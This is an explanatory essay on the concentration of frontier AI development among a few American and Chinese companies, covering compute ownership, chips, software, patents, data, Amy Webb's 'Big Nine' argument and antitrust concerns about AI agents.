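# AI development by a few American and Chinese companies, and whether it serves the public

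## The companies that lead AI and the inputs they control

A small number of companies in the United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Together with the firms that supply and part-own them, they also hold most of the chips those systems run on and much of the software, data, patents and research money behind them. People disagree about whether this harms the public. Among those who think it does, some blame how few companies there are, some blame the rivalry between them, and others blame the different ends that American and Chinese companies serve. Other people think the rivalry protects the public, since a company with strong competitors has to keep its prices down and its customers happy.

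People who argue about whether AI is "socially beneficial" often have different benefits in mind. Four criteria cover most of what they care about. Safety is whether AI systems cause serious harm, through accidents, misuse or their makers losing control of them. Accountability is whether anyone outside a company can find out what it is doing and make it answer for the results. Distribution is how far the profits, cheaper services and access go to shareholders, workers, customers or other countries. Public need is whether companies build what the public needs, including things few customers can pay for, such as a tutor in a language with a tiny market. The same decision can do well on one criterion and badly on another. A company that releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, spreads the gains widely but cannot take the model back if someone finds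 a dangerous use for it.

### The developers and their owners

A developer is a company or laboratory that trains AI models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Five American developers have the most computing power for making them: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; Meta Superintelligence Labs, part of the company that owns Facebook and Instagram; and SpaceXAI, which was xAI until Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX absorbed it. The best-known Chinese developers are Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of Kimi), Z.ai, MiniMax and ByteDance (creator of TikTok).

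Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, its yearly statistical survey of the field, gives a rough measure of their output. Of the 95 "notable" models that appeared in 2025, OpenAI made 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic seven, xAI five and DeepSeek four. Companies working without academic partners produced 87 of the 95, and universities working alone produced one.

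The chapter counts 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, while Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter lists 59 and 35. The web page's numbers are probably the current ones. Both sets come from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, which continues to add models from past years, and the printed chapter used a copy from 12 February 2026. The web page also has a corrected figure for water use, which suggests a later revision, though Stanford HAI does not explain the change there. The ratio is about 1.7 to 1 either way, but it is not a reliable measure of who is ahead, because Epoch's staff choose the models by hand, for technical advance, historical importance or citations, and a developer that releases one excellent model adds only one to the count.

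Google and Meta pay for their laboratories from their own revenue, most of which comes from advertising. Both are publicly traded companies whose founders hold a majority of the votes. SpaceX went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide for investors. Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba is a listed e-commerce and cloud company and an investor in Moonshot. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, and Z.ai and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

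OpenAI and Anthropic had no such parent company, so they raised much of their money from their suppliers. OpenAI began as a non-profit. In October 2025 it reorganised into a foundation, which formally keeps control, and a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, then held about 27% of the corporation, The Decoder reported. Four months later, OpenAI announced $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). By the end of March the funding round had grown to $122 billion, at a valuation of about $852 billion, according to Daiwa Institute of Research (2026). Investors in the round received roughly a seventh of the company, so Microsoft's share has probably shrunk, although Microsoft took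 part too. In June OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing, AP (2026) reported, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since ruled out a listing this year, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to figures from the final prospectus cited in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought another $26 billion of stock privately alongside the public sale, and Google's 13.4% includes its part of that purchase. All of these companies make chips or memory, or rent out computers.

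Amazon and Google have no vote in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, describes a structure in which its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a single special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. The shares that went to business partners carry the usual claim on profits but generally no vote.

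The suppliers also have power over AI companies through contracts. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion over about ten years, whether or not it uses the capacity. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts the company's commitments to all suppliers at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the big cloud companies' online marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023, and those companies keep a fee on each sale. In its filing, quoted by Lichtenberg, Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

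### Chips and cloud capacity

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. It reaches them through a chain of suppliers, with few to choose from at several stages. Nvidia designed the chips behind more than 60% of the world's AI compute, by Stanford HAI's count. Google and Amazon design most of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small and growing share. Nvidia has its chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which fabricates virtually every leading AI chip, including AMD's. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

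The hyperscalers are at the end of the chain. These are the few companies that own very large data centres and, in most cases, rent out capacity in them. The American ones are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They decide who gets their machines, when and at what price, which is the plainest influence that any input gives. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers might put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". They can also see Anthropic's prices and terms on the platforms they run, and what they learn could help their own models. Google, for example, sells Gemini to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers for Claude.

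Customers also have some influence over their suppliers. Four or five customers account for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, and a cloud company that expects $110 billion from one tenant has good reason to keep that tenant solvent. Zinner also points out, about Anthropic's suppliers, that having a contractual right does not prove that anyone has used it. Their agreements cover delivery milestones, the release of financing and what happens if rent goes unpaid.

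Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These are the best public estimates, and they are based on company disclosures, analysts' figures and spending data. Epoch AI converts every chip into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would have the same peak speed at low-precision arithmetic. The conversion is rough because it ignores differences in memory and software.

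Google alone had about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, or some 5 million H100-equivalents. Almost 4 million of those were TPUs, the chips it designs itself. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, less than any one of Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta. Both shares come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese share excludes chips smuggled in despite American export controls and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch thinks smuggling is significant but too small to close the gap.

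Owning compute and using it are different things, and they give different pictures of who is powerful. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the five largest American developers had at their disposal in December 2025, for research, training and serving customers:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Whose machines, mainly |
|---|---|---|---|
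| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | its own |

OpenAI may have used more compute than any other developer while owning almost none of it. Google owned three times as much compute as its own laboratory used. The rest of Google's compute went to cloud customers and to the systems that rank search results, videos and advertisements.

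The estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). So the leading developers used between 30% and 40% of the total. Smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and fields such as biology and robotics used much of the rest.

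These numbers are a year old, and the industry's stock of compute triples every year. OpenAI's supply grew faster, about seventeenfold in two years. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced deals for up to five gigawatts of capacity with Amazon and another five with Google and Broadcom. By comparison, all the data centres OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Anthropic also agreed to rent a whole data centre and part of a second from SpaceX, another frontier developer, for as much as $15 billion a year.

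Economists often boil ownership shares down to a single number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To get it, take each company's percentage share of a market, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Five equal companies score 5 × 20², or 2,000. One company with 60% and eight with 5% each score 3,800, even though there are more of them, because squaring gives large shares extra weight. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, rounded and divided by a world total of 20 million, give this:

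| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 million | 5% | 25 |
| Total | 14.25 million | 71.25% | 1,239 |

The other 29% adds almost nothing if thousands of small owners hold it. If every remaining owner were as large as Oracle, which is about the most the ranking allows, it would add about 140 points. The index for AI compute therefore lies between about 1,240 and 1,380. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Markets between 1,000 and 1,800 are customarily called "moderately concentrated".

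Figures on who owns AI chips are not enough to show that buyers can choose among competing sellers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Meta owns over a tenth of the world's AI compute but has no cloud business, so a start-up cannot rent machines from it. Google keeps around half of its capacity for its own use. Customers with long contracts, such as Anthropic, have already reserved much of the capacity that is nominally for rent.

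The companies in the table also operate in several markets, each of which would have its own index. They buy chips, rent out computing capacity and sell models. In the chip market, Nvidia's share of over 60% would by itself contribute at least 3,600 points. The calculation also treats Amazon, Google and Microsoft as unrelated, although all three own part of Anthropic and two of them own part of OpenAI. An antitrust authority would have to define the product and customers in question before it could use the index to assess market power, which is a company's ability to set prices or terms without losing its customers to rivals.

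### Frameworks

Developers write their models in a framework instead of programming chips directly. A framework is a software library that supplies the standard building blocks and does the calculus that training requires. The two most important are Google's JAX and PyTorch, which Meta developed and which has belonged to a foundation under the non-profit Linux Foundation since 2022. Both are open source, so anyone may read, change and use the code for free. A company that disliked Meta's or Google's plans for a framework could copy the code and develop its own version. Controlling a framework therefore gives rather little power, mostly a say in which features and chips get attention first.

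The stronger tie is to the software beneath PyTorch. When a programmer writes a line in PyTorch that multiplies two large tables of numbers, PyTorch checks which chip is present and passes the job to a routine for that chip. On an Nvidia chip, the routine comes from CUDA, the programming system that Nvidia has built up since 2007, along with its libraries for linear algebra, neural networks and moving data between thousands of processors. CUDA is free to use, but Nvidia owns it, and it runs only on Nvidia's chips.

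In principle the same line of PyTorch runs on an AMD chip or a Google TPU, because those companies supply their own routines. Switching is harder when a model needs something the standard routines don't do, or don't do fast enough. One example is FlashAttention, a much faster way to carry out the central step in language models. Its inventors released it in 2022 as CUDA code for Nvidia's chips. Versions for AMD's chips came later, and the inventors tuned a further version to one generation of Nvidia processor. A research group that relies on such code and wants to change supplier has to wait for someone else's port or write its own, then find out why training runs slower or gives slightly different numbers. PyTorch is free and open, but the years of tested code underneath it make Nvidia hard to leave, which lets Nvidia charge more than a rival with an equally fast chip could.

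Nvidia chips account for at least 191 of the 317 entries in Stanford HAI's tally of the hardware behind notable AI models since 2017, and Google's TPUs account for 72. The tally covers only models whose hardware is known, and the leading developers now disclose little, so it probably understates recent use of chips other than Nvidia's. Google trains Gemini on TPUs, and Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia's processors. In China, American export controls cut off much of Nvidia's supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia there during 2025 as the largest source of new computing power, at least on paper. Huawei's chips need entirely different software from Nvidia's.

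Companies with large engineering teams can leave Nvidia's CUDA software if they have enough reason to, but a university department or a ten-person start-up mostly cannot. It has to pay Nvidia's price for chips or rent them from someone who did. AI agents that rewrite code should make switching cheaper, which would reduce dependence on CUDA most for small users.

### Patents

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, for about twenty years and only in the country that granted it. The owner can charge for a licence, refuse one, or keep the patent in reserve to trade if a competitor sues. In principle, a company with patents on a step that every AI model needs could charge the whole industry for using it.

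China received 74.2% of the 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, compared with 12.1% for the United States and about 3% for Europe, according to Stanford HAI. The American share was 42.8% in 2015.

The United States leads China when AI patents are ranked by citations instead of by number. Researchers treat a citation in a new patent application as a sign that the older patent was useful. American patents received 51.9% of all citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8%. About 44% of Chinese AI patents had no citations after ten years, compared with 19% of American ones. Citations are also an unreliable measure, because inventors everywhere favour patents from their own country and economists dispute how closely citations follow technical importance. Even so, the change in ranking is a good reason to distrust the raw count.

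National patent totals are also a poor measure of control over AI. A patent granted only in China has no legal force in the United States. The totals do not show who holds the patents, and a thousand patents spread across five hundred firms and universities give none of them much control. Many owners never enforce their patents. Google has an American patent on the transformer, the design underlying nearly all large language models, but there is no public sign that it has tried to stop competitors from building their businesses on transformers.

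Patents have mattered a great deal when one company held patents that nobody could work around. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) gives the example of AT&T, whose research arm, Bell Labs, did the early work behind the semiconductor industry. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case with the US government and agreed to license its more than 7,800 patents for free. Economists who studied the settlement found 15% more follow-on invention in fields outside telecommunications, and small and medium-sized companies did much of it. AT&T had also held back inventions that might have hurt its telephone business, including the answering machine.

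Nobody holds a position like that in AI patents today. Developers protect their methods mainly by keeping them secret. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, of which 80 were released without their training code and four with code under an open-source licence. Secrecy can be worse for outsiders than a patent, because a patent expires and its owner must publish how the invention works.

### Data

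A language model learns mostly from text, but also from images, recordings and examples of good answers. Developers get this material from three kinds of source, some much harder for newcomers to access than others.

Public web text is the most open kind of training data. Anyone with enough storage can copy a large part of the web, and non-profits offer ready-made copies. Google still has an advantage, because a website that blocks its search crawler disappears from Google's search results but loses nothing by blocking a start-up's crawler. The supply is also getting worse. Epoch AI has projected that developers could use up the available stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. The marketing firm Graphite, whose figures Stanford HAI reproduces, found that by 2025 AI was writing slightly more than half of newly published online articles. AI-written text has helped in the later stages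 of training, when developers refine a model's behaviour, but there is no good evidence yet that it can replace human text in the first and largest stage.

Licensed archives are collections of newspapers, books, scientific journals or medical records that their owners can withhold. Access costs money, which favours richer companies. Amazon signed a licence with The New York Times in May 2025, and Meta was reportedly talking to news publishers later that year. Using such material without permission can cost more. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and it paid a $450 million instalment in August 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A company that can raise more than $80 billion in a day can absorb a settlement that size, but it would put a small developer out of business, so small developers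 have to be more careful about what they train on. An exclusive licence would shut competitors out of an archive however much they could pay.

Records of users' behaviour are the hardest input for outsiders to get. They include the search results people click on, the videos they watch to the end, the questions they ask a chatbot, and whether a programmer keeps or deletes code that an AI tool suggested. Companies seldom sell these records. They collect them as customers use their products, so a company with many customers can improve its product and attract more, while a newcomer starts with none, even if it has a better idea. OpenAI has around a billion users. Google and Meta have had such records for two decades and already use them to train the large models that choose what people see in their feeds. To address this advantage, a US federal court in 2025 ordered Google to share some of its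 data on users' searches with competitors, as part of the remedy for its illegal monopoly in search.

Careful selection can partly make up for having less data. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, whose developers focused on removing duplicates and poor text. It has nearly ninety times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, yet Stanford HAI calls their results comparable on several benchmarks. That is generous for one of them, a high-school mathematics contest where the OLMo family scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored 92.7% in Stanford HAI's own chart, but the result is still strong for a model of that size. However, cleaning data could not give the Allen Institute a record of what a billion people typed into a chatbot and which answers they liked. Developers publish almost nothing about how much such records improve their models, so outsiders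 can only guess at the size of the advantage.

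## The view that market pressure and state direction both steer AI away from the public

Amy Webb thinks that the people who run the leading AI companies mean well, but that investors in the United States and the Communist Party in China push them in directions that don't serve the public. Webb is an American futurist who advises large companies, government agencies and the armed forces on how technology may develop, and teaches strategic foresight at New York University's business school. In *The Big Nine*, Webb (2019) named nine companies that she thought controlled the future of AI but were "beholden to investors and government officials". Six are American: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), IBM and Apple. Three are Chinese: the search company Baidu, the online retailer Alibaba, and Tencent, which runs the messaging and payments app WeChat.

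### From nine companies to a missing plan

A month after the book came out, Webb explained the argument in a long interview, CXOTalk's *Emerging Technologies 2019*. She said her research on AI kept leading her back to the same nine companies. They built the frameworks, custom chips and algorithms, held most of the patents, hired the best researchers and had the best university partnerships. Start-ups connected their products to these companies' systems. A business that ran its AI on one company's cloud would find it difficult and expensive to move it elsewhere, even when the software was open source. Patents probably add the least to the nine companies' power, since rivals can work around any company's AI patents.

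Webb defines AI as a system that uses data to make decisions towards an outcome somebody has chosen in advance. The system's builders choose that outcome, so it matters to her who controls the tools. One of her examples is software that screens job applications. She said it discarded the CVs of computer science graduates who had also studied theology, music or comparative literature because it treated them as anomalies, though she would have thought them better candidates. The people who build such systems are also much alike. AI and Faith's review, *The Big Nine*, quotes her description of them as "affluent and highly educated", mostly male, and graduates of the same universities.

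The American companies are publicly traded, and Webb argues that shareholders leave them no time to work out what might go wrong. In PBS's *Author Amy Webb on Her New Book, "The Big Nine"* (2019), she cited a recent earnings call at which Google alarmed investors by disclosing a large research budget. Public money could have given researchers an alternative, but she told CXOTalk that the United States had no budget for basic AI research outside the military. Prominent researchers therefore go to the companies for money and promise breakthroughs, and the companies' investors expect products in return. She overstated the gap, because the National Science Foundation was funding AI research at the time. President Trump had also signed an order on AI in February 2019, though it brought no new money. She was right that companies were building the technology, and universities now produce hardly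 any notable models on their own.

Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent have shareholders too, but Webb says that Beijing decides what they work on. In *The future of AI*, an interview with Rotman Insights Hub at the University of Toronto's business school, she said that Google and Apple competed to develop driverless cars, while the Chinese government assigned driverless cars to Baidu and health to Tencent. Other Chinese companies, such as Pony.ai, also went on developing driverless cars, so the assignment was looser than her example suggests. Webb also said that 58 countries were already receiving Chinese networks, smart cameras and data-collection methods through the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. She expected Chinese methods of controlling citizens to spread with the equipment.

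Michael Krigsman, who interviewed Webb for CXOTalk, asked whether the core issue was the consolidation of talent and capital combined with a lack of transparency. "No, the core issue is that we aren't doing any long-term planning," she answered. She described the United States as having three capitals: Washington for government, New York for finance and the West Coast for technology. She said they depend on one another, but she saw little sign of strategic planning in any of them. In her view, each does what it thinks best for itself, nobody models the risks properly, and speed comes before safety. She said ordinary people are "stuck in the middle", with little idea of how decisions are made.

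The "we" in Webb's answer refers to Americans. She told Krigsman that China does the opposite and has a long tradition of planning. But in a passage from her book in NYU Stern's *In an excerpt from her new book, "The Big Nine"* (2019), she writes that both Wall Street and Beijing press the companies to meet "shortsighted expectations". Both claims can be true if a government plans decades ahead for its own power while hurrying its companies. But then a lack of planning can't be the main fault in both countries, because China has a plan and Webb objects to its purpose. In her account, the failing they share is that the public has very little say in what companies build.

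Webb doesn't think the companies are evil or that they set out to harm anyone. She wrote that they "aren't the villains in this story" and are "our best hope for the future". Porchlight Books' *The Big Nine* quotes both lines, though its reviewer, Dylan Schleicher, trusts the companies rather less than she does. She calls the American six the "G-MAFIA", an acronym of their names, and says she doesn't mean it as an insult. She worries about concentration but doesn't think it is the root of the trouble. Later in the CXOTalk interview, she said that the free market was failing and complained of "an extraordinary amount of consolidation".

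### Three futures and an alliance

The second part of the book imagines three futures that run to 2069. In the optimistic one, as VentureBeat (2019) describes it, leading companies join democratic governments in 2023 to declare AI a public good, and federal money frees the companies from having to please shareholders. In the pragmatic one, reforms are small, and households have to pick Google, Amazon or Apple because one company's appliances won't work with another's. In the catastrophic one, governments and companies ignore every warning, and many professionals lose their jobs. China eventually builds a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, to exterminate the populations of the United States and its allies.

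Webb told Rotman Insights Hub that the optimistic future had about a 10% chance, the pragmatic 50% and the catastrophic 40%. She showed no calculation and said that the odds changed with the whims of the president, so they mainly reflect how pessimistic she was in early 2019. VentureBeat's reviewer thought that parts of the worst case read like science fiction. He also noticed that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent hardly appear in any of the three futures, which focus on the Chinese government. That is a gap, because half of Webb's argument is about how state direction affects companies.

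Webb wanted the federal government to pay for basic research so that companies could keep a risky system "boxed in" until they knew that its benefits outweighed its dangers. She also wanted investors to give developers more time and let them spend part of their research budgets on risk assessment (Lew, 2019, *Amy Webb on the Future of AI*). Public money could still pay for work that no investor wants, but it could no longer replace the investors behind the leading developers. The US government spends roughly $200 billion a year on research of every kind, including weapons, while Anthropic alone has promised its suppliers around $900 billion over the coming years. Walsh (2019), in *Science Book Review*, warned that governments may not provide more money without demanding more oversight.

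The larger proposal is the Global Alliance on Intelligence Augmentation, or GAIA, an international body whose members would include countries and big technology companies. It would write common standards, model long-range risks and correct biases in training data. Webb told CXOTalk that GAIA would not be a regulator and that members would join for economic reasons. China would join only if its economy still gained, and the United States only if it could avoid rules that stifled growth. If China refused, the other countries would go ahead without it and use their combined economic weight as leverage.

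By August 2019 she was describing a much stronger body, one that most people would call a regulator. In Silicon Republic's *Futurist Amy Webb envisions how AI technology could go off the rails* (2019), it would enforce standards and test advanced systems before companies could sell them. A company that joined would gain from better shared data but lose from a test that delayed its product, particularly if a competitor outside the alliance could skip the test. Neither interview explains how the alliance would make up for that loss.

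Webb called country-level AI regulation "a terrible idea". She reasoned that an enforceable rule has to be specific, and that a specific rule about such a fast-moving technology will end up outdated or impossible to apply. This is a good objection to a law that names a particular technique, but a weaker one to a law that imposes a general duty, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release, and lets an agency keep the tests up to date. GAIA would face the same problem, because its standards would also have to be specific to be enforceable, but it would have the advantage of reaching across borders. AI companies have since offered the G7, a group of rich democracies, an international order based on standards. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that governments should accept the offer but make it enforceable.

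Webb gives members of the public a smaller role. She advises them to check their privacy settings and read the terms of service. Science News' *Nine companies are steering the future of artificial intelligence* called this advice "somewhat perfunctory". The reviewer, Maria Temming, thought that readers might come away feeling like extras in a film about tech giants and world leaders. Her criticism also applies to GAIA, whose seats would go to governments and companies even though Webb complains that the public has no say. Webb was bolder about distributing the gains. At the Aspen Ideas Festival's *Thinking Machines and the Future of Humanity* (2019), she proposed a "digital dividend" that would give everyone a share of what technology companies earn from collecting data.

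### What the argument depends on

If a hundred companies of equal size built America's AI instead of six, their shareholders would want products just as soon. The shareholders might even press harder, because a company with a secure income can wait longer for returns, as Google did when it paid for years of AI research out of its advertising profits. More companies would not produce more planning, which is consistent with Webb's answer to Krigsman.

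A hundred companies would also give customers more choice and limit the damage from any one company's mistake. A biased CV filter, for example, is far worse when every employer uses the same one. But the people building AI might be no more varied if all hundred companies hired from the same few universities. Inside Higher Ed discusses this part of the book and puts much of the blame on universities that teach computer science without ethics. A hundred companies would also make GAIA harder to set up. Nine companies and two governments can at least meet in one room, which may be partly why Webb sees hope in the companies she worries about.

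Krigsman also asked Webb how AI differed from any other technology. She replied that a relatively small group of people at a few companies designs algorithms that drastically affect everyday life, and that outsiders can't see how. So her argument does depend heavily on concentration. Without it, the part about American companies would apply to any industry with impatient shareholders and products that can hurt people. Drug companies fit that description, yet they spend years on trials because the law forbids them to sell untested medicines. The comparison supports Webb's point about shareholders but counts against her view of national regulation.

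Her argument about China depends on the two countries' different aims. Morris, in *The Big Nine*, quotes a passage in which she warns that two countries "with competing political interests" are building AI although their economies are closely tied. This condition is called cross-purposes, meaning that developers pursue different ends and do not coordinate. Different ends cause harm when both sides' systems reach the same people, or when one side's success limits what the other can do. A company that makes software for hospitals and another that makes it for farms have different ends but do not get in each other's way.

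Webb's example, in Lew's account, is social credit, the Chinese practice of rewarding and punishing people according to records of their behaviour. She warned that Americans without a score could be locked out of the global economy within a decade. That looks unlikely now, since China has never given even its own citizens a single national score. More plausibly, a country that puts one side's AI into its ministries and phone networks may get that side's rules on privacy and speech with it. Safety standards that one bloc adopts don't bind the other. Different aims also give each side more reason to fear the other's victory, which researchers who model AI races call enmity.

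If American and Chinese developers wanted the same things, these dangers would shrink, but the rest of Webb's case would still apply. Two groups of companies that both pursued quick profits could neglect the public in the same way. The cross-purposes argument would also apply to two governments with a thousand companies on each side, not just to nine companies.

### The list since 2019

Only three companies on Webb's list, Google, Meta and Alibaba, are among the eleven developers (five American and six Chinese) that now stand out. Microsoft and Amazon matter mostly as suppliers and part-owners of other developers, and IBM, Apple, Baidu and Tencent are no longer among the leaders. Webb left out OpenAI, which already existed, and Nvidia, the dominant chip designer. Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not yet been founded when Webb wrote the list.

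This weakens her claim that the future of AI belonged to those nine companies. It does less to weaken the claim that a few companies control what is needed to build AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic caught up with machines and money from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. DeepSeek is a better counterexample to that second claim, since a hedge fund backed it.

The newcomers also cast doubt on how much of the hurry comes from the stock market. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when a non-profit controlled it and its shares weren't publicly traded, and was selling subscriptions about two months later. The need to raise capital and the fear of rivals are more likely explanations. Investors have also been more patient about spending than Google's earnings call suggested, and have financed computing contracts that run into the 2030s. Unhappy shareholders at Google and Meta can sell their shares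 but can't outvote the founders.

Webb continued to expect the American six to grow, telling the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk (2020) that they would keep consolidating power and probably wouldn't agree to a break-up even if Congress passed antitrust measures. In 2026 she still criticizes a lack of planning, but now mostly among AI's customers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why the AI economy is like a bad dating app*, reports her description of executives stuck in "pilot purgatory", running one AI trial after another without putting any to lasting use. *Top futurist Amy Webb sees Fortune 500 firms suffering from 'learned helplessness'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that she told a conference in October that large companies were spending heavily on such trials "with no strategy ahead of them". She also said that some companies pay outsiders to build what becomes their own core technology, then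 find that they are stuck with those outsiders.

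## The view that a few companies hold too much power

Webb blames impatient investors and the Chinese government, and treats the small number of companies as a secondary worry. Others see the small number itself as the harm. Antitrust campaigners fear that companies which already dominate search, phones, office software or cloud computing will use that position to take over AI too. A smaller group of researchers worries that AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize control of a country.

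### How power in one market carries into another

Alvaro Bedoya, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made an early version of the market argument in November 2023. He said big technology companies owned or controlled most of what it takes to dominate AI, from semiconductors to the user interface, according to *The AI Supply Chain* by the AI Now Institute. The institute is an American research group that studies the power of technology companies.

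In a 2025 report, the AI Now Institute argued that Amazon, Microsoft and Google would profit whether compute stayed scarce or models became cheap to run. They control the supply of compute, and if models were cheaper to run, people would use them more, with much of that use taking place in the three companies' data centres. As an example, the institute cited the day in January 2025 when a cheap model from DeepSeek alarmed investors. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17%, but those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose, which the institute attributed to those companies' control of products and routes to customers.

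One day's share prices are weak evidence. The report also said there was little market demand for AI, and doubted that OpenAI could make much from ChatGPT's users. Demand has since grown enormously, which contradicts the forecast but supports the argument about cloud owners, who earn more as more people use AI.

Cloud companies can extend their position by investing in AI developers. Microsoft gave OpenAI cheap computing. In return, according to AI Now's account of the terms in early 2025, it received a commitment to spend billions on its cloud, 20% of OpenAI's revenue, access to OpenAI's intellectual property and the exclusive right to host the service through which other businesses use OpenAI's models. The two companies have since renegotiated, and OpenAI has also taken money from Amazon. In a January 2025 report on such partnerships, FTC staff (2025) warned that they could make it harder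 for developers to change cloud supplier and could give the cloud companies sensitive information that nobody else has. In *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (2026), written for a series with AI Now, Kaltheuner and Saari compare this money to a "private industrial policy" because it determines which developers get to grow.

A company can also bundle its AI with a product that people already pay for, so a rival has to persuade them to pay for a second one. Microsoft added its assistant, Copilot, to its Microsoft 365 office software and raised the price. Default settings also favor a company's AI, but less visibly. If a phone comes with one assistant installed and connected to the side button, most people will never look for another.

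### The agent as gatekeeper

The campaigners' newest worry is the personal AI agent, a program that carries out tasks, such as booking a holiday, instead of only answering questions. George Colville of the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, writes in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released one for consumers since the middle of 2026. He expects the companies to aim for a single assistant through which people do nearly everything online. The company running it could charge shops for access, favour advertisers, choose which news people see, or use what it knows about a customer to work out the highest price that person would pay.

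Suppose an agent takes a 10% commission on flights. To receive $300 for a seat, an airline then has to charge about $333. If a competing agent took 3%, the airline could charge about $309 there. Being able to switch to the cheaper agent protects customers, but much less so if the first agent holds three years of their messages, preferences and payment details and won't transfer them.

Sally Hubbard, also of the Open Markets Institute, approaches the problem through the law of agency, under which an estate agent or a lawyer has a legal duty to serve the client. The institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* summarises her report, in which she asks how an AI agent can serve its user if the company controlling it profits from surveillance or from "extracting tolls". A conference paper, *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), similarly distinguishes agents that serve a platform from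 agents that answer to their users.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence. Even if the three had equal shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, would be above 2,350, which counts as highly concentrated. The authority counts ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT as agents, so its figure covers much more than shopping and booking.

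In the French figures, OpenAI and Anthropic are both in the top three, though neither owns a phone operating system or a dominant office suite. Microsoft, which owns Windows and Office, is not in the top three. This weakens the campaigners' case in one respect, because it shows that bundling and defaults have not been enough to win so far.

The companies that control phones and apps may matter more from now on. Anyone can offer a chatbot through a website, but an agent that rearranges a meeting has to read the user's email, check the calendar and send a reply, which requires the cooperation of whoever controls the phone and the apps. In the summary of its opinion *AI agents*, France's Autorité de la concurrence concludes that starting an agent business is easier than training a model, because a newcomer can build on someone else's model, but that growing is harder. The newcomer lacks the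 established companies' users and data, and each additional task costs money to run.

### From Google's chips to a plane ticket

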